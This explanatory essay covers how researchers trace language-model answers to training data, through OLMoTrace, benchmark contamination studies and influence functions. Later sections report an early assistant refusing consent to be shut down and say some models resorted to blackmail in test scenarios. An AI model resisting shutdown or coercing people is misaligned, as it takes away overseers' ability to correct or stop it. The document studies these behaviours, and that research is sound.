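The tool's announcement, *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), traces one wrong answer to the training data. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pre-training text ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace matched the answer to several examples in the post-training data. The institute then removed material containing such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

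Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research showing that the knowledge cutoff date a model gives often does not match the information it has learned.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation, because the matching examples were about the same narrow subject as the answer and gave the same wrong date. But the training data probably also lacked the right answer. Web pages from 2022 or earlier could hardly have stated when the training data for a future model would end, so the model could have learned the date only from later material. Removing the false examples should make "August 2023" less likely, but it would not teach the model to say "December 2022".

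The match does not prove that the examples caused the error. Liu says only that the model may have learned the date from them, and does not report retraining the 13B model without them. A different answer from the 32B model would be weak evidence that the examples were the cause, since that model also differed in size and in other parts of its post-training.

A match is much less informative when the model could easily have produced the answer another way. Anthropic had studied how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to calculations inside the model. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the institute's researchers then found the same sum, with its answer of 95, several times in OLMo's training data, and suggested that a model might simply be repeating it. That is possible, but a model that had learned to add would also answer 95, whether or not it had seen the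 sum. The two findings also concern different models, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the sum is in Claude's data.

In both cases, the match shows that the text was available to the model during training, not that the model used it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though it made intuitive sense that a model would draw on text it had seen.

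### Errors that the training text already contained

Some errors come from mistakes in the training text. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, told GeekWire that the team had traced some of the models' false claims to documents that were themselves wrong. If those documents were the cause, the models had accurately repeated what they learned.

OLMoTrace helps here because a user can often open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. Finding the same claim in ten documents is weak evidence on its own that the claim is true, since they may all have copied it from one another. Finding a false document also does not rule out other causes of the error. The corpus may contain hundreds of pages with the correct answer, and one would then still have to explain why the model reproduced the false claim.

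OLMoTrace searches only for what the model wrote, so it finds pages with the right answer only if they happen to share wording with the model's answer. If a model writes that Ilse Korvath was born in Vienna, the tool may find a page with the same claim, and a user may conclude that the model copied it. To find out whether the training text also contained the correct birthplace, Graz, the user would have to run a separate search for Korvath and Graz.

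## Familiar problems with the details changed

Most users cannot search a model's training text, but anyone can alter a well-known problem and see whether the model still solves it. Suppose a user asks which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or two kilograms of bricks, and the model answers that they weigh the same. That is the answer to the old riddle, in which both weigh a kilogram. People usually infer that the model memorised the riddle and missed the change.

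A model might also solve an original problem and fail a variant for other reasons. The variant may be harder, for instance because its numbers are larger. Its wording may be rarer, and Jang and colleagues' small models often failed to recall a fact when the question ended in unfamiliar words. The marking program may misread a correct answer. The model may also have treated the change as a misprint and answered the question the user probably meant to ask.

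One way to check whether the model took the change for a misprint is to add that the change is deliberate. If the model then picks the bricks, it could make the comparison all along. But the extra sentence may have drawn its attention to a change it had missed, so this check does not fully separate taking the change for a misprint from overlooking it.

### One altered problem, step by step

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The size of the fruit makes no difference, so the solution is:

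1. Sunday's kiwis: 2 × 44 = 88
2. All three days: 44 + 58 + 88 = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both correctly calculated 88 kiwis for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small ones, which left 83 and gave a total of 185.

Without the remark about size, the problem has the same correct answer, 190, so neither model can have copied its wrong answer from a solution to that version. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data included similar problems in which such a remark called for a subtraction. If so, the models applied a pattern from many problems to one where it does not hold. That is closer to failed generalisation than to memorisation, because removing any one of those problems from the training data would probably not change the answer.

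The models may instead have treated the remark as a hint that the small kiwis should not count, because maths problems rarely include irrelevant details. Asking for the total "including the small ones" would help to test this. If a model then answers 190, it can do the calculation, and its original mistake was in interpreting the question.

### New problems to match an old test

The kiwi problem is modelled on those in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GSM8K became a standard test of reasoning, and because it is public, its questions may have ended up in later models' training data. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making the model better at maths.

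To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new test, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

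The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People asked to spot the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K, also did about equally well on both.

Among the models tested in 2024, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With tests of this length, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points for a model that gets 60% right, so a consistent pattern within a family is better evidence than a small gap for one model. For some of the models, people read the badly formatted answers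 that the marking program might have missed, and the results hardly changed, so faulty marking was not the main cause of the drops.

Contamination seems to explain only part of the gap. A model that has trained on the GSM8K test questions should usually give them a higher probability. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few of the questions, gave them a high probability and still had almost no gap. One of the models with the largest gaps gave them a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on problems similar to the test, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Choosing a version this way would inflate the score even if the model had memorised nothing.

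The gap also doesn't mean that the models were only repeating memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the problems, none of which could have been in its training data.

### The same problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp with irrelevant remarks like the one about small kiwis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested in 2024.

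| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names did. Memorisation could explain this, since a memorised answer stays right when only a name changes, but so could ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

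Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that most of the falls in score could be due to chance. A model that can solve 88% of such problems will often score anywhere from 82% to 94% on a given set of 100, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall of about six points is only weak evidence of a real decline. By their test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. When they looked at sets of seven models together, they found some evidence of a general decline, but not strong evidence.

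Two of those four significant results are doubtful for another reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical scores on the new versions for the base and assistant models of Gemma 7B, and likewise for Llama 3 8B, although the scores on the originals differ by 17 and 13 points. This looks like a copying mistake, and it affects both the largest fall and the only significant rise.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but argue that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

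The new versions may also be harder because they can use larger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500, with 85 to 200 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in sums of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with a range that includes the original ones. This 4.5-point difference is equal to most of the model's overall fall in accuracy, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point.

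### Different causes in different models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for some problems being harder than others, so it compared each original with its own variants. They found a significant change in eight models. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a real fall of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 originals.

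They confirmed that the variants had larger numbers overall. To adjust for this, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so 62 adds 1.79 and 300 adds 2.48. After this adjustment, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues rewrote the original prompt's eight worked examples in four ways, which gave some clues about the causes. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when the examples used ordinary language, but not when they showed it how to write a Python program to do the calculation. This suggests Phi-2 could set up the problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For the smallest Gemma model, the gap closed when the examples first listed every quantity, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to.

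Memorisation was the best remaining explanation for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Larger numbers did not account for their falls, and the gap disappeared whenever the familiar prompt changed. One would expect this if the familiar format had helped the models reproduce learned solutions, but also if they were sensitive to formatting in general, which Długosz and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

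All these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. In March 2026, researchers repeated part of the work with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o current in 2024 (*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, 2026, on the forum LessWrong). Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for about 1,000 questions. With all the remarks included, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

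GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and passed only 117 of 945. It passed a remark that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which left two prices to choose from. On the 117 questions whose remarks passed, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, and none of the falls was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was among the models whose accuracy held up, so progress since 2024 cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the remarks probably made the questions ambiguous.

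This is good evidence that 2026 models can ignore a plainly irrelevant remark, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The filter may also have removed too many questions. If GPT-5.5 tends to treat a remark as relevant in the same cases as the tested models do, it will have removed the questions they get wrong, including any that a person would find unambiguous. Testing people on the same questions would help settle this.

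One of the 2024 results is also hard to explain as a reasonable reading of ambiguous questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models eight worked examples in which the correct solution did not use an irrelevant remark. The examples should have made clear what to do, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

### What a fall in score can show

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination more directly. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results, along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of all the questions and 18.1% of those in science, technology and mathematics were contaminated.

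This shows that the questions are on the web, but it doesn't show that any model trained on them. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 5.4 points to scores in science, technology and mathematics. They did not measure this increase, but calculated it by multiplying an accuracy of 74% by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

When GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. In mathematics it fell from 41.6% to 36.5%, and in computer science from 67.7% to 54.1%. The models may have relied on familiar wording, but the rewritten questions also add a step, because a model first has to work out what each description refers to.

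The audit also shows how marking can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options. Another test hid a word in each of the 513 questions. R1 never supplied the exact word, while the other five models did so at least half the time. Reddy and Karmakar treat this as a sign of an unusual kind of memorisation. More likely, the marking program could not read R1's answers because the model writes out long reasoning first.

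If the variant is no harder than the original and the marking is sound, a drop in score too large to be chance shows that the original score overstated how well the model handles that kind of problem. The drop does not show the cause, which could be training on the test itself, training on many similar problems, or the developer choosing the version that scored best. An unchanged score does not show that the training data was free of test questions, because a strong model may have seen every question in a test and still be able to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues tend to explain the small gaps between leading models' scores on the two tests this way.

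### Memorisation advantage in code

The same uncertainty affects tests of programming, as *Learned or Memorized?* shows. Its researchers audited eight open models that write code on 19 benchmarks, by altering each question in small steps. If the question was in English, a program paraphrased it more and more heavily. If it was a piece of code, the program gave random new names to more and more of the variables, which does not change what the code does. Models answered each version three times, and the researchers calculated

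sensitivity = largest fall in average score from one version to the next

If a model scored 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25 on successive versions, its sensitivity would be 0.55, the drop from 0.85 to 0.30. The researchers expect performance to collapse suddenly on a memorised question once the wording no longer matches, but to decline gradually if the model understands the task. They call the benefit from having seen the question in training a "memorisation advantage". But they acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that the model knows too little about the task to cope with small changes.

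The more plausible explanation depends on the task. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most coding tests. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so memorisation is a good explanation there. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, where its sensitivity was much lower.

All the models were fairly sensitive when writing tests for existing programs, with typical values of 0.4 to 0.7. The pattern was very similar across three benchmarks. It is unlikely that every model had memorised all three to about the same degree. More likely, the task is hard and none of them had learned it well. Sensitivity was below 0.3 for describing code in English, probably because training data contains so much code with descriptions attached.

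Low sensitivity does not prove generalisation either. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a public collection of security flaws that researchers had suspected of being in training data. The models may have learned to recognise such flaws, or, as the researchers point out, they may have seen the examples so often that they recognised them even with the variables renamed. A model that gave the same answer for all code would have a sensitivity of zero.

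### Documents that show a method

In all these tests, researchers use a model's answers to infer what it learned. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked at the training documents instead. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pre-training documents by their estimated effect on each answer from two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

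Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 that needed simple mathematics. For the mathematics, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations.

At least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. This was true for only two of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's, even though Ruis and colleagues also counted questions whose steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, appeared in separate documents.

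The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for finding a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. This mostly did not happen with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. A model that has learned a method this way should be able to handle new numbers if it can do the arithmetic.

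The answers missing from the highly ranked documents are more informative for the sums than for the other tasks. The researchers searched part of the sample and found solution steps for 13 of the 20 sums in documents that had not ranked highly, so the text was available but had little influence. They found only three such steps for the slopes and equations combined. Most of those answers were absent from the sample, so they could not have ranked highly in it.

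The sample was also only a small part of the pre-training data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning might be rare ones outside it, and these might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic but did not rule it out. They ignored the influence of fine-tuning data, and they did not repeat pre-training without the influential documents to see whether the models got worse. They did make a similar check on fine-tuning, where removing the most influential documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

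The study also covered types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so its results concern how models get mathematics right rather than why they get it wrong. The results still suggest what to look for when a model makes a mistake. If it gives the wrong birthplace for Ilse Korvath, it makes sense to search the training text for a page that names Graz. If it gets a slope wrong, it would be more useful to check whether the text explains how to calculate slopes, because the absence of that particular answer is very weak evidence of what caused the error.

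## Influence functions and the model that objected to shutdown

Ruis and colleagues could rank documents by their effect on an answer because other researchers had made the method computationally practical a year earlier. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously analysed this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

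One of their examples came from an early AI research assistant at Anthropic. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant replied that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning" and did not consent. It might have recited a passage from a novel, or imitated how machines talk in fiction. It might also have been planning to reach some goal that required it to keep running, though the researchers thought this rather implausible. Any of these could produce the same words, so the researchers looked for the training text that had made the reply more likely.

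### Deriving the formula

If a developer adds a second copy of one passage to the training text and trains the model again, the difference between the two models' outputs is the effect of the extra copy. An influence function estimates this difference from the first model alone. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise *J*(θ), the average loss over *N* training examples. If one example *z* gets a little extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes

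*J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ)

where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. Setting ε to 1/*N* is the same as adding a second copy of *z*, and setting it to −1/*N* is the same as removing *z*.

The best parameters depend on ε, so call them θ(ε), and call the original ones θ\*. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

As ε rises from zero, the second term starts to grow at the rate ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*). The parameters have to move so that the first term changes by the opposite amount. How far they must move depends on the Hessian, *H*, a table with one row and one column for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one parameter changes, so the whole table describes how the loss curves around θ\*. The two terms cancel if

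*H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

Multiplying a change in the parameters by *H* gives the resulting change in the gradient. Multiplying a change in the gradient by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives the change in the parameters that would produce it.

The last step is to get from the parameters to the output. Let *f*(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to the reply. By the chain rule, its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

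influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ\*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

Multiplying this by 1/*N* gives the estimated effect of one more copy of *z*.

The formula multiplies a query gradient, an inverse Hessian and a training gradient. The query gradient is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the reply more likely. The training gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on *z* pushes them. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data, because a push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in those where it is steeply curved. A passage gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the reply more likely.

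### An example with three numbers

One example is a model with a single parameter θ, which should be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², the best value of θ is their mean, 5. The formula can estimate how θ would change if the 9 counted twice.

The gradient of the loss is θ − *x*, so for the 9 it is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because this gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. The output of interest is θ itself, so the query gradient is also 1. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, so adding one extra copy of the 9 to the three numbers should move θ by 4/3, or about 1.33.

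| Change to the data | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 9 twice | 5 + 1.33 = 6.33 | (2 + 4 + 9 + 9)/4 = 6 |
| Remove the 9 | 5 − 1.33 = 3.67 | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |

The predictions have the right direction but the wrong size, because the formula extends a straight line from the starting point. It divides the 9's distance from the mean, which is 4, by three in both cases. It should divide by four when there are four numbers and by two when there are two. With a million numbers, the same error would be about one part in a million, so it matters little for a single document in a huge corpus. The formula has much more serious problems when applied to language models.

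### What the formula computes for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. But many different settings of a large network's parameters can fit the training text equally well, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and at that point the curvature in some directions may be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

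Researchers usually deal with this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian *G*, a similar matrix whose curvature is never negative. They then add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, dividing by it makes a push 1,000 times larger, but with damping of 0.1 the factor is only about 10. Damping also changes the answer. In the example with three numbers, λ = 1 would halve the predicted movement, so the formula would give 5.67 for counting the 9 twice, although the true value is 6.

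Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula estimates. Their answer starts from the finished model and looks for new parameters that minimise

change in the model's predictions on its training data + ε × loss on *z* + (λ/2) × (distance from the current parameters)²

The solution is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the model that results from adjusting the finished model to fit *z* slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its parameters almost the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this objective rather than an approximation to retraining.

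Bae and colleagues tested this on five image-recognition networks by deleting random training examples, one at a time. They compared the change in loss on test images that the formula predicted with the change they measured after retraining the networks from scratch. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks, which makes the formula close to useless for predicting the effect of retraining. The formula's predictions had a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF.

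"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" argues that the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining is not really an error. Retraining changes a network in ways unrelated to the deleted example, for instance because the network trains for longer, and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) leaves these changes out. This is reasonable for finding mislabelled images. But whether an error comes from missing data or memorisation depends on what training on different text would have produced, and a slightly adjusted copy of the finished model can't settle that. Chance variation between training runs also makes the true effect of one document hard to measure.

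### Making the inverse affordable

A full Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works as follows:

1. It treats the layers of the network as independent and ignores every entry of the Hessian that links two layers.
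2. Within a layer, each weight connects one input to one output. Its gradient at a given token is the value of the input multiplied by an error signal at the output. EK-FAC treats the inputs and error signals as unrelated, so it needs only one table for pairs of inputs and another for pairs of outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has a million entries, whereas the full block of the Hessian would have a trillion.
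3. The two tables give a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move, with a rough curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one again, using gradients sampled from the model. This is the eigenvalue correction.
4. It adds the damping to each curvature and divides by the result.

The steps that need the most computation happen once per model, and each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications. The previous standard method could take thousands of iterations for every query. In tests that included the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the older method. Leaving out the Hessian and comparing the gradients directly gave worse results. With that shortcut, the top-ranked text for the shutdown reply was the transcript of a craft tutorial. Later studies such as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026)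 still use EK-FAC.

The other step that takes a lot of compute is calculating a gradient for every piece of training text. Doing this for the whole corpus would take about as much compute as pre-training, and a simple implementation would have to repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues sometimes searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, according to a variant of BM25. This takes little compute, but it favours passages with the same wording as the query. For most results they instead computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries, whose gradients they had compressed to fit in memory. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, or about 5 billion tokens.

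### From shared words to shared themes

The researchers analysed models of four sizes. For the smallest, with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences for the shutdown reply were about subjects such as Anglican bishops in colonial America and an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "continue existing" with the reply, but almost nothing else.

For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene with Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2010*. Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with people and asks why they cannot stay. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert who encounters a snake. Grosse and colleagues see the wish to go on living or operating as a common theme.

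They found similar differences for other replies, some of which the table shows.

| Reply | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a deal that trades harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom", like the reply | An article on designing safe goals for AI agents |
| Solves a word problem about selling clips | A legal document about clips that held up a lift | An explanation of how to average the number of friends people have |
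| Jokes that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the reply mentions | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |

These examples make the contrast look neater than it is. The researchers sometimes showed a lower-ranked passage because it was more interesting. They also left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. Those sequences often looked irrelevant, but the researchers do not know whether their influence was an error or a real effect.

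The full list of the top ten sequences for the shutdown reply at 52 billion parameters is more mixed. Five involve machine or alien minds, including a home assistant that won't unlock the front door because its owner wants to buy a takeaway. But one is about a car dealership that lost a truck to fraud, and another is an argument about an American intelligence report. Some wording also still overlaps with the reply. In one story, an alien considers whether to let humanity "continue existing".

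A test with translations is better evidence because it left less room to pick examples. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, one of which was the shutdown reply, and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same query. At 810 million parameters, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. English sequences share very few words with a Korean reply, so most of this influence must depend on meaning.

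Model size made less difference for simple facts. For the query that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the answer in models of every size.

### Did stories about AI cause the reply?

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the reply probably came from imitation at an abstract level, and they describe their results as weak evidence against planning. If the model had learned to plan from a very large number of examples, each example would have had too little influence to appear in a list of the top sequences.

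Retraining on different text is a more direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models behave badly more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

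This is evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, which makes it more plausible that science fiction contributed to the shutdown reply. It does not show that the scene with Hal mattered, or that the assistant would have agreed to be shut down if its training data had contained no such stories.

### Small influence and recitation

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. An influence of 0.1 would make it about 11% more likely. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that the researchers studied in detail had a sequence scoring above 1.

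For most queries, the highest influence scores roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Even so, no single sequence came close to explaining a whole reply. If a reply has 70 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, its log-probability is about −49, so a sequence that raises it by 0.1 accounts for very little of the total.

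Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for a wider audience, concludes from these small scores that the model does not seem to recite individual training examples. That may well be right, but the scores alone don't show it, because memorised text can also have low scores. Grosse and colleagues also analysed six famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory, and in every case the top 100 sequences all contained a nearly identical passage. The top sequence had an influence of 0.452 for part of the Gettysburg Address, but only 0.009 for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, which the model had surely memorised.

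The likely reason is that Tolstoy's sentence appears so often in the training text that the model has little left to learn from another copy. A researcher checking whether a model recited something should therefore read the top-ranked passages as well as their scores. None of the top-ranked passages for the shutdown reply was a near-copy, though the search by shared words should have favoured near-copies. The researchers also examined many ordinary replies and found no clear case of a copied sentence.

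EK-FAC can also divide an influence score between the layers of the network. Influence on famous quotations and simple facts was mostly in the upper layers, while influence on mathematics, code and translation was mostly in the middle ones. Where the influence falls is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is reciting a sentence or recalling a fact it could put in other words.

### When the order of the words is reversed

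Influence functions also gave early evidence of the weakness that Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. Grosse and colleagues noticed it in the training sequences that were most influential for the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington. Nearly all of these sequences mentioned the first president before naming Washington.

To test this, the researchers invented a fact, with the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer "Zorald Pfaff". They then wrote sentences that were not in the training text and calculated the influence each would have. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as its meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing.

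Sentences that began with Zorald Pfaff had much less influence, and deleting the part about the presidency did not reduce it further. The remaining influence must have come from the name itself, so the reversed sentences apparently did not teach the model who the first president was. An invented fact about the composition of a substance called gleem gave the same result.

Translation showed a similar effect. One sequence with English sentences followed by their Chinese versions had an influence of 0.116 on a translation from English to Chinese. When the Chinese versions came first, the influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

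The researchers suggest that a model's lower layers represent words it has already read, and its upper layers prepare the words it is about to produce. Training on a sentence that starts with Zorald Pfaff would then change how the model reads the name, but not how it produces it. Wang and Sun later proposed a similar explanation. The formula only describes small changes around the finished model, so it could miss a way of learning to reverse facts that develops over a long period of training. But Berglund and colleagues got the same result by training models, so the formula's approximations are unlikely to explain the effect.

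### What the analysis left out

An assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned wrote the shutdown reply. Analysing that assistant would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues calculated how training text affected the probability that smaller, pre-trained models gave to the same words. Their results help explain how a pre-trained model might come to write such a reply, but not why the fine-tuned assistant objected rather than consenting. The researchers are also unsure how far the results apply to the larger assistant, because influence changed so much with size in the models they analysed.

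The search for influential training sequences covered only a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed some with more influence than any it found. This may not matter much for a widespread theme such as survival, because other passages on it would turn up, but it matters a great deal for an obscure fact. If a search covers 1% of the corpus and only one page gives Ilse Korvath's birthplace, the search has a 99% chance of missing that page.

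The calculation covered only the parameters in the network's multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. It treated the attention parameters, which control how information passes between tokens, as fixed. The approximation to the Hessian also cannot represent learning that requires several parts of the network to change together.

### Using influence functions to trace an error

If a model answers "Vienna" when a user asks where Korvath was born, a developer could rank the training documents by their influence on that answer. A page that names Vienna as her birthplace might come first. But some document will rank first even if the corpus contains nothing about Korvath, and the top documents might then be about other Austrian botanists. The ranking covers only documents in the corpus, so it cannot list the missing page that would have given the right answer.

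In later work on self-preservation, Anthropic tested sixteen leading models in scenarios where they could sabotage a company. Some, including GPT-4.1, resorted to blackmail about 80% of the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic, in an explanation published on 8 May 2026, blamed stories about machines resisting shutdown.

Anthropic had considered three possible causes of the behaviour in its own models: training that accidentally rewarded it, poor generalisation from other parts of that training, and gaps in the safety training. The company decided that the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task, so in the test scenarios the models relied on what they had learned in pre-training. A ranking of pre-training documents could not have revealed this gap, though it might have found the stories.

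The formula can still help with missing data, because it can score a document that was never in the corpus, as it did for the sentences about Astrobia. A developer could write a page that gives Korvath's birthplace as Graz and calculate its influence on the answer "Graz". From a high score, the developer could predict that adding the page would help, without retraining the model. But, like retraining with added pages, a high score would not prove that the corpus lacked such a page, so the developer would still have to search for one.

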